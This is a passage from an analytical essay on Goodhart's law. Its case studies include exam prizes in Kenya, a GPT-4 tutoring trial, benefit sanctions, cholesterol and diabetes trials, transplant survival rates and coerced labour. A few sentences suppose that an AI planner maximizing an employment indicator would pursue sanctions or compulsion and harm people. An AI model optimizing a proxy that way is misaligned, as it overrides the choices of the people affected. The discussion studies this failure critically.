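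In the second year, the schools with prizes scored 0.22 standard deviations higher on this formula than the schools without. Glewwe and colleagues worked out where the gain came from. Averaged over the seven papers, an absent pupil received about 13 marks, while those who sat the exams averaged 38, so sitting the exams raised a pupil's average by about 25 marks. The share of pupils who sat them rose by 7 percentage points, which added about 1.8 marks, or 0.14 standard deviations, to the school average. Higher marks among those who sat the exams added another 0.08, so about two-thirds of the gain came from attendance on exam day. The dropout rate, which the charity had hoped to reduce, did not change.

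Even the remaining third is doubtful evidence of learning. The charity also set its own exams, without prizes, and in the second year most of the questions asked pupils to fill in a blank. The schools with prizes did no better than the others on these exams, although the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate gain. Their pupils improved more on multiple-choice questions than on the rest, which suggests that they had learned to guess instead of leaving blanks. Headteachers reported more exam-preparation sessions. Teachers in the region missed about one day in five, and attendance did not improve at the schools with prizes. Three-quarters of the teachers interviewed said that they were setting more homework, but their pupils' answers did not support this. A year after the prizes ended, the schools that had been offered them no longer did better on the formula.

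What a pupil has learned counts toward her school's score only if she sits the exam, and the teachers mostly raised scores by getting more pupils to sit it. The charity could probably have produced much of the same rise without the teachers by paying the exam fee of about $2 a pupil. The extra practice may have widened some pupils' options, because results in the national leaving exam decide who goes on to secondary school. But secondary places are limited, so any gain would have come largely at the expense of other children.

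People were not optimizing very hard here, since the prize was a suit or a tea set, and the indicator moved by about a fifth of a standard deviation. Even weak optimization can cause this failure because people start with whatever raises the score with the least effort, and it is much easier to persuade a child to turn up for an exam than to teach her fractions. Suppose that the effort needed to raise either V or X grows with the square of the increase, and that raising V takes four times as much effort as raising X by the same amount. Someone who wants the largest possible U for a given effort will then get four-fifths of the increase from X, whether that effort is a few evenings' work or a ministry's whole budget.

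V falls only if the two kinds of effort compete, for example when coaching takes time away from lessons. Glewwe and colleagues found no sign of this in Kenya, perhaps because the coaching took place outside school hours. A similar scheme in India even raised scores in unrewarded subjects.

### Practising mathematics with a chatbot

In one trial, pupils' practice grades rose while their learning suffered. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, tested two chatbots based on GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, on nearly a thousand high school pupils in Turkey. GPT Base worked like ordinary ChatGPT, while GPT Tutor drew on material from teachers and gave hints instead of answers. A control group had only textbooks and notes. The pupils had four 90-minute practice sessions in the autumn of 2023, according to the Hechinger Report, an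 education news outlet. Before each session a teacher reviewed the topic with the whole class, and afterwards the pupils took a test without help.

Pupils with GPT Base got grades 48% higher than the control group during practice, but 17% lower on the unaided exam. Practice grades normally give a teacher some evidence of learning because pupils have to work out the answers. These pupils could get the answers from the chatbot, and many used it as a "crutch", as Bastani and colleagues put it. Their practice grades rose without the work through which they would have learned.

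The safeguards in GPT Tutor removed most of this harm. Its users did 127% better in practice than the control group, who had a textbook, but about the same on the exam, so they had not learned noticeably more, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education*. A school that judged by practice grades would have chosen GPT Tutor and greatly overrated it. It would also have ranked GPT Base above the textbook, even though pupils learned more with the textbook.

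The optimization was again slight, since the teenagers only wanted to finish a set of exercises and nobody was searching for the chatbot that would raise practice grades the most. Newer models solve far more mathematics problems correctly than GPT-4 did, so they would probably raise practice grades further, but this trial does not show how they would affect learning.

An unaided exam is also an indicator, and perhaps the wrong one. If these pupils will always have chatbots, their capability sets arguably already include every problem a chatbot can solve. Bastani and colleagues answer that generative AI makes mistakes and that its users have to be able to check its work. Someone who can solve a problem without the chatbot also has an option that someone who depends on it lacks.

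### Job placements in American training programmes

An agency that trains unemployed people wants to improve their prospects. The improvement is the difference between what happens to a trainee and what would have happened without the training, and nobody can observe both. The Job Training Partnership Act, which governed the main federal programme for disadvantaged workers in the United States in the 1980s and 1990s, avoided this problem by measuring outcomes alone. Local centres earned a larger budget if enough of their trainees had jobs, at good enough wages, when they left the programme or 13 weeks later. Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2002) explain in *The Performance of Performance Standards* that such measures are attractive because they are cheap and quick, while a proper estimate of a programme's effect usually takes years.

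A trainee's wage is what she would have earned anyway plus what the programme added. If the goal, V, is the programme's effect, the wage she would have earned anyway is part of X. A woman who would have earned $12 an hour without training, and earns $12 after it, raises the centre's score more than one whose wage the training lifts from $5 to $9. A centre can therefore raise its score by admitting people who hardly need training, a practice known as cream skimming. Heckman and colleagues also point out that good training often leads people into further study, which lowers their employment and earnings for a while and raises them later. Effective training may therefore lower the centre's score at 13 weeks.

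An experiment at 16 of the programme's more than 600 centres made it possible to check this. The centres admitted some accepted applicants at random and turned the others away for 18 months. In *Do Short-Run Performance Measures Predict Long-Run Impacts?*, Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2011) divided the adults into 43 overlapping groups by characteristics such as age, schooling and recent work, and compared each group's short-run outcomes with the programme's effect on that group's earnings and employment over 18 and 30 months.

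The short-run outcomes predicted the programme's effects very poorly. In 32 comparisons, covering four measures for each sex, they never explained more than 13% of the variation in effects between groups, and many of the relationships were in the wrong direction. Among women, each extra dollar of hourly wage on leaving was associated with about $580 less benefit from the programme over 18 months, though that estimate is only borderline significant. Having a job was a somewhat better predictor for men. Of the six other studies of such predictions that Heckman and colleagues found, four reached similar conclusions and two had mixed results. The most favourable study covered a scheme that trained all its participants for a single occupation, home care.

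This is stronger evidence that the indicator was bad than that pursuing it did harm. Cream skimming seems to have done little harm and may have helped slightly, since the people who would have done well anyway did not consistently gain less than others. The estimates for many groups are imprecise, and the 16 centres were volunteers. Comparisons between groups also cannot show whether the targets made staff work harder, which might have benefited everyone. The case does show how easy it was to raise the indicator through selection. Staff already had to decide whom to admit, and the prospect of a larger budget gave them a reason to decide differently.

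### Benefit sanctions

Governments also pressure job seekers themselves by cutting the benefits of those who don't apply for enough jobs or who turn down suitable ones. If the indicator is the number of people on the unemployment register, it improves whenever someone leaves the register, whether or not they have found work.

Arni, Lalive and van Ours (2009), in *How Effective are Unemployment Benefit Sanctions?*, followed nearly 24,000 spells of unemployment that began in Switzerland in 1998 and 1999. About one in five led to a warning, and about one in twelve to a sanction, which could stop all benefits for up to 60 working days. A warning raised the rate at which people found jobs by 17%, and a sanction raised it by another 16%. But warnings also raised the rate at which people left the labour force by 89%, and sanctions raised that by another 67%. Only about 12% of spells ended with the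 person leaving the labour force, compared with 80% that ended in a job. Many of those who left came back later, and Arni and colleagues suspect that some gave up their benefits to keep looking for work without the pressure.

People who were sanctioned before finding work left or lost their new jobs at a 15% higher rate and earned less. Over the two years after they left unemployment, a sanction cost them a net 30 days' full pay. The final version of the study, which Arni, Lalive and van Ours published in 2013, again found that sanctions led to shorter jobs and lower earnings. Warnings alone reduced earnings but did not make jobs less stable.

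The Swiss authorities did not issue warnings at random, so these estimates depend on a statistical model that uses the timing of each warning to separate its effect from that of differences in the kind of people who tend to receive one. Without this adjustment, warnings appear to slow people's return to work slightly.

British evidence points in a similar direction but is weaker. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) completed a draft study of sanctions under Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, in August 2020. It withheld the study until April 2023, when freedom of information law forced its release, as Markson (2023) reported in *Long-suppressed DWP report shows benefits sanctions 'slow progress into work'*. Sanctioned people's claims were 8% shorter than other people's, but most of those whose claims were cut short did not move into paid employment, according to the advice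 site Benefits and Work, in *Newly published secret sanctions report shows sanctions don’t work*. DWP's draft, *The Impact of Benefit Sanctions on Employment Outcomes*, estimates that sanctioned people earned £34 a month less than others over the six months after they left the most closely supervised group of claimants. The difference came from lower pay while in work, not from fewer months of work.

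Lancaster University's *New evidence suggests welfare sanctions don’t help people into work* raises the problem that people sanctioned for not applying for jobs would probably have been slower to find work anyway. The British government's draft is therefore poor evidence of what sanctions cause. A review of 94 studies from several countries gives better evidence. It found that sanctions speed up the return to work in the short term but push people into worse jobs, according to the University of Glasgow's *UK Parliament Committee Session on Effectiveness of Benefit Sanctions*. The government does not seem to have replaced its draft. When asked in October 2025 for a recent assessment, a minister referred to it again, according to Parallel Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2025).

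Sanctions can shorten the unemployment register without giving people more freedom, because some people leave it without a job and others take a job they would otherwise have had time to turn down. In Switzerland, a letter was enough to start both effects. A benefit cut also makes refusing work more expensive, so it can narrow people's options even when the employment rate rises, though it doesn't force anyone to work.

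### Drugs that raised HDL cholesterol

People with more HDL cholesterol, often called good cholesterol, have fewer heart attacks. Drug companies therefore developed medicines to raise it, and Pfizer tested one, torcetrapib, on 15,067 patients at high risk of heart disease. All the patients took a statin, and half also took torcetrapib. Pfizer stopped the trial early, in December 2006, and Philip Barter and colleagues reported the results in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2007. After a year, HDL was 72% higher in the torcetrapib group, and LDL, the harmful kind, was 25% lower. But 93 patients in that group died, compared with 59 in the other, and major cardiovascular events were 25% more frequent.

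Torcetrapib also raised blood pressure by about 5 points on average, and this or a related side effect may explain the deaths, which the high HDL itself probably did not cause. In 2017, Michael Lincoff and colleagues reported a trial of about 12,000 patients in which a later drug of the same type, evacetrapib, more than doubled HDL but made no difference to cardiovascular events, which occurred in 12.9% of patients with the drug and 12.8% without it. Another drug of this type, anacetrapib, reduced events by about 9%, but its effect on the harmful kinds of cholesterol was enough to account for that.

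Genetic evidence supports the same conclusion. In 2012, Benjamin Voight and colleagues studied people who carry a gene variant that raises their HDL from birth. If HDL protected the heart as the observed correlation suggests, carriers should have had about 13% fewer heart attacks, but they had about as many as everyone else. HDL seems to be high in people who are healthy for other reasons, so the drugs raised it without acting on those reasons.

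Pfizer optimized much harder than the Kenyan teachers or the Swiss caseworkers. Torcetrapib moved its indicator by more than two standard deviations, about ten times as far as the exam prizes moved theirs. The mistake was of the same kind, but a stronger intervention can have more side effects, and torcetrapib's killed people.

HDL is a proxy for health, and health is a proxy for freedom. Torcetrapib raised HDL without improving health. A drug that prevented heart attacks would normally make people freer too, because people who have not had a heart attack can do more with their lives. But a trial that counts heart attacks does not measure how much more they can do, and a patient in excellent health could still have very few options.

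### Are such errors easy to avoid?

When Garrabrant published his original list in 2017, he thought people usually avoided simple causal failures. The examples he could think of sounded silly, such as eating caviar to become rich. He added that most AI systems did not act in settings where the problem could arise, and that those that did could easily avoid it. His remedy was to work out whether the indicator causes the goal before acting on the indicator.

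He is right that few people get causation backwards so crudely. No Kenyan teacher can have believed that sitting an exam teaches a child mathematics. But in the later paper, Manheim and Garrabrant note that the failure can happen without any uncertainty or misunderstanding. Their example is a developer who uses an accurate model of wind speeds to place windmills, but builds so many that they change the wind.

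The check is also difficult. Data on U and V alone cannot settle it, as the four causal arrangements show. The cases above required a second exam, a randomized trial or years of earnings records. For HDL, the genetic study appeared more than five years after torcetrapib had failed. A planner also has to check every route by which the indicator could rise, including routes the planner has not thought of. The Kenyan charity had thought carefully about how teachers might cheat its formula, but the low marks it gave absentees to keep children in school made exam attendance so profitable.

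An AI system that learns from past data could easily make the same error. Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi showed in *On the strength of Goodhart's law* that a model that ignores the causal structure of its data can end up with a proxy that diverges from the true goal. One of the structures they describe is a hidden shared cause. A planner trained on labour statistics would find, correctly, that people in work tend to have wider options. If it then looked for the cheapest way to raise employment, those statistics would give it no reason to avoid sanctions.

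Garrabrant's remedy works best when the optimizer can try a policy on a small scale and then measure the goal independently. For real freedom, the nearest thing to an independent measure is a questionnaire about what people are able to do, and an intervention can distort those answers too. Knowledge at Wharton reports that the Turkish pupils who practised with AI, even the strongest, overestimated how much they had learned.

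## Extremal failure: indicator values beyond the range where the link was observed

Officials learn how an indicator relates to a goal from the cases they can observe, most of which are ordinary. A labour ministry might have figures for several hundred districts, nearly all with between 55% and 75% of adults in work, and find that people have wider options where more of them work. If it then tries to get 95% of adults into work, it is assuming that this finding holds in a range where nobody has checked it. People's options could turn out narrower than the ministry expects, even if chance did not affect the figures and more employment does widen options everywhere the ministry has looked.

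### A poor approximation or a different process

Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways for this to happen. One is *model insufficiency*, in which the same relation between U and V holds at every level, but people have learned a simplified version of it. A short piece of a curve looks straight, so an analyst who sees only that piece may fit a straight line and extend it too far. In machine learning, engineers may leave the higher powers out of a formula because they make almost no difference in the data, but those powers can dominate once an optimizer moves far from the data. The error X in U = V + X then depends on the situation in a fixed way rather than varying randomly, and it stays near zero within the range of the data but grows outside it.

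The other is a *change of regime*, in which a different process takes over beyond some point, so even a perfect account of the ordinary range would be wrong further out. In one of Manheim and Garrabrant's wind examples, an instrument may read too low in winds stronger than it was designed for, so the usual relation between readings and storm damage fails. In another, wind speed varies with height in one way near the ground and in a different way above the atmospheric boundary layer, the lowest part of the atmosphere, where the ground affects how the air moves.

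In their simplest model of a change of regime, V equals U plus one constant up to a threshold, and U plus a different constant above it. If the second constant is smaller, V drops once at the threshold, then rises with U again by equal amounts. So an extremal failure may be a single drop in V, but it may also be a gradual weakening or full reversal of the link between U and V. A high correlation in ordinary data is compatible with any of these.

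### Three relations with a correlation of 0.99

Suppose the score U follows a standard normal curve, and the goal V equals U up to a score of 2 and 4 − U above it. Each extra point of score raises V by one point up to 2 and lowers it by one point after that. Only 2.3% of cases score above 2, so the correlation between U and V across the population is still about 0.99.

The table compares this reversal with two other relations that have the same correlation. In one, U contains independent normal noise, as in the earlier training-programme example, but with a reliability of 0.98. In the other, V = U − 0.1U², a gentle curve that an analyst could easily mistake for a straight line.

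| Options compared | Typical best score (U) | V with normal noise | V on the gentle curve | V with a reversal at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.51 | 1.30 | 1.54 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.18 | 2.19 | 0.76 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 4.77 | 2.50 | −0.86 |

These figures use the expected best score as the winner's score. This overstates the winner's V at the top of the last column, where V actually averages 1.38, because the best of ten options scores above 2 about one time in five. The simplification makes little difference elsewhere in the table.

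With noise, a longer search always helps. With the curve, it helps less and less. Going from a thousand options to a million adds 1.62 to the score but only 0.31 to the goal. With the reversal, a longer search helps until the list has 30 or 40 options, when the top-scoring option's V averages about 1.6. The top-scoring option out of a million is worse than one picked at random, although a straight line fitted to the whole population would predict a V of 4.6 for it.

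In a plot of a thousand cases from this last example, about 23 would lie beyond the point where the relationship reverses, so the reversal would be easy to see. A ministry with 50 districts would have about one such case, and might well dismiss it as an oddity.

### A normal distribution with an edge

Garrabrant separates extremal failure from regressional failure with an example that starts with two correlated normal variables, U and V. Suppose each has a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.8. The expected V is then 0.8 times U, however high U goes, so the failure is only regressional, and a longer search still finds better options.

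Garrabrant then supposes that only points within a certain distance of the centre are possible. If that distance is 5, U² + V² must be less than 25. The limit rules out only about one case in 5,000, so the correlation hardly changes. But an option with a U of 4.5 can now have a V of at most 2.2, where the correlation alone would predict 3.6, and as U approaches 5, V has to approach zero. A modest search for high U therefore finds options with higher V too, but a strong enough search reaches the edge, where V depends on the limit rather than the correlation.

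In this example, a random search would need many trillions of draws to find a U above 4.9. An optimizer that can construct options instead of drawing them at random could go directly to the edge. Social policy has edges too, because money and hours are limited. A government that spent everything it had on getting people into jobs would have nothing left for the childcare and pensions that allow people to turn jobs down.

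The example with a reversal at 2 contains no regressional failure, because the score determines the goal exactly. Measuring U more carefully would reduce noise but would not remove a reversal or an edge.

### Blood sugar in the ACCORD trial

Doctors monitor diabetes with a blood test called A1C, which reflects a patient's average blood sugar over the previous two or three months. In studies of patients with type 2 diabetes, each extra percentage point of A1C was associated with an 18% higher risk of heart attacks and similar events, and a 12–14% higher risk of death. People without diabetes usually have an A1C below 6%, so some doctors thought that patients would live longer if treatment lowered their A1C to that level.

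Gerstein, Miller and colleagues tested this idea in the ACCORD trial (*Effects of intensive glucose lowering in type 2 diabetes*, 2008). The 10,251 patients had a median A1C of 8.1% and either had heart disease or were at high risk of it. Half of them, chosen at random, received intensive treatment with a target below 6.0%, and the rest received standard treatment with a target of 7.0–7.9%. The groups settled at medians of 6.4% and 7.5%. After an average of 3.5 years, 257 patients in the intensive group had died, compared with 203 in the standard group, or one extra death for every 95 patients treated intensively. The trial's funder ended the intensive treatment 17 months early.

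If U is the fall in A1C, the intensive group did better on the indicator throughout but worse on survival, so optimizing harder did reverse the result. It is less clear that very low blood sugar did the harm, because the trial compared two strategies that differed in other ways too. Gerstein and colleagues could not tell what was responsible. They listed other possible causes, including the speed of the change (A1C fell by 1.4 points in the first four months, compared with 0.6 in the standard group), the drugs, and interactions between drugs at high doses.

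In *Epidemiologic Relationships Between A1C and All-Cause Mortality*, Riddle, Ambrosius and colleagues (2010) found that, within the intensive group, each extra point of average A1C was associated with a 66% higher risk of death. This is the opposite of what we would expect if a low A1C were itself deadly. The risk exceeded that under standard treatment only among patients whose average stayed above 7%, and patients whose A1C barely fell in the first year seemed to be in particular danger. The extra risk therefore appears to have fallen on patients whom doctors pushed towards the target but who did not reach it.

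Riddle and colleagues did this analysis after the fact, and patients whose blood sugar resists treatment may be sicker than others in ways the records miss. The trial also provides little evidence about the target range itself, because patients in the intensive group had an average of 6% or less at only 4.4% of their visits. *Protective effect of intensive glucose lowering therapy on all-cause mortality*, a later reanalysis that adjusted for patients switching treatments, even concluded that intensive treatment reduced deaths.

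The ADVANCE trial also suggests that the level was not the cause. According to *Glucose control and cardiovascular outcomes*, its intensive group reached the same median of 6.4%, and deaths were 7% lower than in its control group, a difference that could be due to chance. These patients had started at 7.2%, so they needed a smaller reduction. Only 2.7% of them had severe hypoglycaemia (dangerously low blood sugar), compared with 16.2% of ACCORD's intensive group.

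Hypoglycaemia is therefore an obvious possible cause of the deaths, and *Clinical and pathophysiological links between hypoglycemia and cardiovascular risk* reports that researchers have linked the two. But the committee that reviewed each death in ACCORD classified only one in each group as probably related to hypoglycaemia. The American Diabetes Association (2024), in *Glycemic Goals and Hypoglycemia*, raises wider concerns about how doctors pursued the target in ACCORD, where they escalated treatment rapidly and gave large doses of insulin early, and patients gained a lot of weight. It also cites a pooled analysis of ACCORD, ADVANCE and two other trials, which found no difference in mortality between more and less intensive treatment.

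Newer drugs can lower blood sugar with much less risk of hypoglycaemia. Diabetes on the Net describes a trial, published in 2025, that compared tirzepatide with an older drug, dulaglutide, in about 13,000 people with diabetes and heart disease. Tirzepatide lowered A1C by about 0.8 points more, and over a median of four years 8.6% of the patients taking it died, compared with 10.2% of those taking dulaglutide. Deaths were a planned secondary outcome, and that result still needs confirmation. Tirzepatide also caused more weight loss, and the American College of Cardiology's *SURPASS-CVOT* (2026) quotes the investigators as saying that further analysis is needed to work out which of the drugs' effects mattered. Still, a larger fall in A1C evidently need not bring more deaths.

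However, *All-Cause Mortality in Patients with Type 2 Diabetes*, an observational study, found higher mortality at very low and high A1C than in between. Illness may explain both the low readings and the deaths that accompany them, because seriously ill people often eat little, which lowers their blood sugar.

ACCORD is good evidence that pursuing an extreme target can kill people, but only weak evidence that the extreme value itself is harmful. In the torcetrapib trial, similarly, a side effect probably caused the harm. The extremity of the target still mattered, because doctors aiming for 7.5% had no reason to use so many drugs so quickly. A target can be dangerous even if few people reach it, because getting close takes drastic measures. The harm seems to have faded over time. *Nine-Year Effects of 3.7 Years of Intensive Glycemic Control on Cardiovascular Outcomes* (2016) found no remaining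 difference in deaths from all causes, although cardiovascular deaths were still 20% more frequent in the intensive-treatment group.

The link between A1C and damage to the eyes, kidneys and nerves weakens at lower A1C levels but does not reverse. According to the American Diabetes Association, lowering a very high A1C to a moderate level prevents most of these complications, and going from 7% to 6% prevents far fewer, a pattern like the gentle curve in the table. The association recommends a goal below 7% for many adults and accepts lower levels for those who can reach them safely.

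None of these results measures what patients were free to do. Patients in ACCORD's intensive group had monthly visits at first and then one every two months, and doctors changed their medication more than twice as often as in the standard group. Each year about 3.1% of the intensive group had an episode of hypoglycaemia that required medical help, compared with 1.0% of the standard group. Someone who fears such an episode may stop driving or going out alone, so the treatment could shrink a patient's capability set without affecting mortality.

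### One-year survival at a transplant hospital

For years, American regulators judged transplant programmes largely by the share of patients still alive one year after the operation. Nationally, 91.5% of patients who received a new heart between January 2016 and mid-2018 lived that long. Most of these survivors have recovered to some degree, so survival is usually a good sign that a patient can do more than before the operation.

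In 2019, ProPublica's *Audio Shows Hospital Kept Vegetative Patient on Life Support* reported on Newark Beth Israel Medical Center in New Jersey, where the one-year survival rate for heart transplants had fallen. Of the 38 people who received a heart there in 2018, six had died within a year, for a survival rate of 84.2%. A seventh death would have lowered it to 81.6%. A programme too far below its expected rate risked an audit and, at worst, the loss of federal funding.

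The patient most likely to be the seventh death was a 61-year-old man who had not woken up since his transplant in September 2018. The team believed he never would. In a recording of an April 2019 staff meeting obtained by ProPublica, the programme's director told colleagues to keep the man alive at least until 30 June, the date of the next report on survival rates. He also advised them not to offer the family palliative care, which aims at comfort, until a full year had passed. He called the plan unethical but argued that the programme could save nobody if it closed.

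The hospital replied that excerpts from long medical discussions could distort their intent when taken out of context, and said it was reviewing the programme. The patient was still alive on the anniversary, so he counted as a success. The Becker's ASC article *Newark Beth Israel Medical Center, cardiologist accused of negligence* reports that he never woke, that he died in 2022, and that his sister sued the hospital.

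The survival rate was below average, not extreme, and the team was trying to stop it from falling further. Patients usually reach the anniversary because they have recovered, but this man reached it because staff kept him alive with a feeding tube and, at night, a ventilator. That is a change of regime for the individual patient. It is also a causal failure, since the treatment raised the indicator without restoring any of his options.

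Surviving longer probably neither increased nor reduced his freedom, because he had almost no options either way. But his sister lost her say in his care. He had appointed her to make medical decisions for him, yet according to ProPublica nobody at the hospital consulted her about his future care for ten months.

Another patient's case looks more like a reversal, though a much milder one. In May 2019 he was in good spirits and hoping to go home before a holiday weekend. According to his medical record, he would stay in hospital until 27 May to reach the one-year anniversary of his transplant. Three people familiar with his case told ProPublica that he no longer had any medical need to be there. He believed he was being kept in because of his blood pressure, and said he was grateful for his new heart. The hospital's precaution protected its survival rate but kept him from spending the weekend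 with his family.

The recordings come from a single hospital, where ProPublica identified at least four patients whose treatment the survival rate seemed to have influenced, so the evidence cannot show how common the practice was. Other transplant centres protected their survival rates by turning down very sick patients or imperfect organs, much as job-training centres benefited from admitting people who hardly needed training. In November 2019, the government stopped requiring transplant programmes to submit outcome data to receive federal payments, but a federally funded registry continued to publish survival rates.

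### Employment rates in the poorest countries

Some of the world's highest employment rates are in its poorest countries. The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, estimates that more than 80% of people aged 15 and over have work in Madagascar, compared with about 60% in Germany. In its guidance on the employment indicators for the Millennium Development Goals, the ILO warned that rates above 80% usually indicate many low-quality jobs. It has also said that a rate may be high because young people have little chance of an education and take any work they can find. People without savings, a pension or unemployment benefit cannot afford to study, retire or wait for a better job. They are in the same position as Cora, who worked full-time because it was the only combination open to her.

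Among richer countries, a higher employment rate more often means that employers are hiring and that parents can find childcare. Suppose a planner learned the link between employment and freedom from those countries, then searched the whole world for the country with the highest rate to copy its policies. Selecting on the rate would probably be enough to lead the planner to a place where people work because they have no alternative.

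Hours of work follow a similar pattern. Alexander Bick, Nicola Fuchs-Schündeln and David Lagakos reported in 2018 that adults in low-income countries work about 50% more hours a week, on average, than adults in high-income countries. They found that both men and women work more in poorer countries, as does every age group, including people old enough to be retired in a richer country.

In the 1990s the economic historian Claudia Goldin argued that women's employment follows a U-shaped curve as countries develop. In very poor countries, many women work on family farms or in household businesses. When incomes rise and production moves to factories, fewer women work, partly because their families can manage without the extra income and partly because of a stigma against wives doing manual work for wages. Later, as more girls finish secondary school and can get respectable office jobs, women's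 employment rises again.

On the left side of the U, women's employment rate falls as prosperity rises, so the link appears to reverse. But the fall can reflect either more freedom or less. Some women stop working because their families can now afford it, while others stay at home because neighbours would despise their husbands if they took factory jobs. The curve itself is also disputed. Isis Gaddis and Stephan Klasen found in 2014 that its shape depended heavily on which data they used.

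Part of the contrast between rich and poor countries comes from how statisticians define employment. They long counted people who grew food mainly for their own households as employed. In 2013 an international conference of labour statisticians restricted employment to work for pay or profit, which lowers the employment rate wherever subsistence farming is common. Under the older definition, a high rate could partly reflect how many families had to grow their own food.

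Among countries at the top of the range, a higher employment rate often goes with narrower options. Poverty explains much of this, so it does not imply that a rich country would make its people less free by raising its rate to the same level. In Iceland, roughly three-quarters of people over 15 work, one of the highest rates among rich countries, and people have pensions and unemployment benefits to fall back on. If that rate rose to 90%, it might be because nearly everyone had found a job they wanted, or because the government had made it impossible to live without one.

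## Raising attainment by removing the option to refuse

A government that wants nine in ten adults in work can get part of the way by helping people who want a job but can't find one. After that, it has to turn to people who don't want one. There is an argument that further increases in the employment rate will then tend to mean less freedom, and that the same goes for any other functioning that people might reasonably decline.

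1. Some people who are free to achieve a given functioning decline it.
2. When attainment is nearly complete, these people make up most of those still without the functioning.
3. The indicator counts the functioning and gives no credit for the option to decline it.
4. Further gains therefore have to come from the people who decline, either by changing what they want or by removing the option.
5. An optimizer that maximizes only the indicator has no reason to avoid either.

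The second premise is mostly arithmetic. Suppose that 60 of 100 adults have paid work, 20 want it but can't get it, and 20 don't want it. Those who don't want work make up half of the people without it. If the government finds jobs for ten of the people who want them, that share rises to two-thirds, and if it finds jobs for all 20, the share rises to 100%. This assumes that the government helps willing people first. It may not, because a job seeker with a severe disability could need expensive support, while a retired bookkeeper could start next week if her pension stopped. An optimizer might therefore turn to compulsion well before it ran out of willing people.

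The fourth premise is too strong. Better pay or shorter hours will persuade some of the people who decline work to take it, and such offers add to their options. But each further offer has to be more generous than the last, because those who still decline are the hardest to persuade. Stopping a pension, by contrast, saves money. The argument needs only the weaker claim that, at some level of employment, compulsion becomes the cheapest way to get one more person into work.

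### Two employment programmes

In a hypothetical group of 100 adults, 80 choose paid work and 20 choose care, study or retirement. A public allowance lets any of them live without a job. Programme A adds childcare and part-time posts, and 84 people work. Programme B withdraws the allowance, and 97 people work, while the other three have enough savings to live without a job.

| | At the start | Programme A | Programme B |
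|---|---|---|---|
| In work (U) | 80 | 84 | 97 |
| Able to refuse paid work | 100 | 100 | 3 |
| In work and able to refuse it | 80 | 84 | 0 |
| Out of work by choice | 20 | 16 | 3 |

Programme B beats A by 13 when ranked by U, but A ranks higher on freedom because nobody loses an option under it and some parents gain one. B harms not only the 17 people who take jobs but also the 80 who were already working, who can no longer stop working to nurse a parent or get away from a bullying manager. They now have no more choice than Cora had, but an employment survey wouldn't detect this because their behaviour doesn't change.

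Since ΔU = ΔV + ΔX, the error X must rise by more than the indicator U whenever the goal V falls. If B lowers V by 10 points on the same scale, X must rise by 27 points for U to rise by 17.

Programme B is a causal failure because it raises employment by bypassing people's choices. It would do this at any starting level, and governments have used benefit sanctions at ordinary rates of employment. Near full employment, though, few ways remain to raise the rate by giving people more options, so a further rise is more likely to come from compulsion. The failure is also partly extremal if the planner has studied only places where people work by choice.

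The example leaves out public spending. Withdrawing the allowance saves money that could fund lower taxes or better hospitals, giving other people more options, while childcare costs money. If the saving were large enough, B might even produce a higher V. Its supporters would need evidence other than the employment rate to show this, because the rate would be 97% whether or not they were right.

### Soviet laws against "parasitism"

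The Soviet constitution of 1936 made work a duty for every able-bodied citizen, on the principle that whoever does not work shall not eat. On 4 May 1961 the Russian republic issued a decree against people who avoided "socially useful work" and led a "parasitic way of life". Courts could confiscate property they had acquired without labour and banish them for two to five years to designated areas, where they had to work.

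In March 1964 a Leningrad court used the decree against Joseph Brodsky, a 23-year-old poet and translator who later won the Nobel Prize in Literature. According to the journalist Frida Vigdorova's notes from the hearings, the judge asked who had recognized him as a poet. She sentenced him to five years, of which he served about eighteen months in a village in the Arkhangelsk region. Brodsky did work, but he had chosen an occupation that no employer recorded.

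The decree also covered people who took a job only for appearances while living on private dealing. In later decades, many writers and musicians protected themselves by taking undemanding jobs as night watchmen or boiler-room stokers, as the rock singer Viktor Tsoi did in Leningrad. They kept some of their freedom because the state could record them as working.

According to official figures, about nine in ten able-bodied people of working age were in work or full-time study by the 1970s, but the decree explains little of that. Few families could live on one wage, pensions depended on years of service, and the state ran nurseries. The decree's timing only partly fits the argument. Most people who could work already did by 1961, so the decree affected a small remainder, but the Soviet government had used force before employment was high. From 1940 to 1956, a worker who left a job without permission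 could go to prison for two to four months. Courts also used the 1961 decree against petty traders, drinkers and nonconformists, whom the authorities had other reasons to punish. The offence of parasitism survived in a later form until 1991.

### Labour transfers in Xinjiang

Officials in Xinjiang, a region of western China that is home to Uyghurs and other mostly Muslim minorities, work towards set numbers of "labour transfers", in which the authorities move rural people into jobs, often far from home. The region's plan for 2021–2025 projected 13.75 million transfers, according to *UN experts alarmed by reports of forced labour* (2026), a press release from the UN human rights office (OHCHR). In June 2026 Chen Ruifeng, head of China's National Ethnic Affairs Commission, said that farm workers had made 16.1 million outbound work trips in the past five years, according to *China's ethnic law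 protects rights of cross-regional employees, entrepreneurs* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. If the two figures count the same thing, the region beat its projection by 17%. Neither figure is a count of people, so a worker who goes out every year for five years adds five to the total.

Some Chinese planning documents treat people's reluctance as the obstacle. Xinjiang's 2017 poverty reduction plan cited as a problem poor people's "insufficient willingness" to take jobs, in an unofficial translation. In a 2018 plan, Chabchal county acknowledged that surplus rural workers did not want to leave home, train or take steady employment. Under its points system, people lost points for being reluctant to train, for not going out to work when they could, or for having "old-fashioned and stubborn ideas". The county was trying to penalize refusal and to change what people wanted, the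 two routes we would expect from the argument.

The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. labor agency details Beijing's 'coercive measures' toward Uyghurs* (2022) describes a February 2022 report by the ILO's committee of 20 independent experts, who check how countries apply its conventions. The committee reported "numerous indications of coercive measures" in the employment of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities, many of them in China's own regulations and policy documents. The signs it listed included townships organizing transfers to meet labour export quotas, security escorts for the workers, workers' inability to change employers freely, and the threat of internment in what Beijing calls vocational training centres for people who did not accept "government administration". China has ratified one of the conventions the committee was applying, which commits governments to pursue full, productive and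 freely chosen employment. A count of transfers doesn't measure whether workers chose their jobs, so it can show progress towards full employment even when they didn't.

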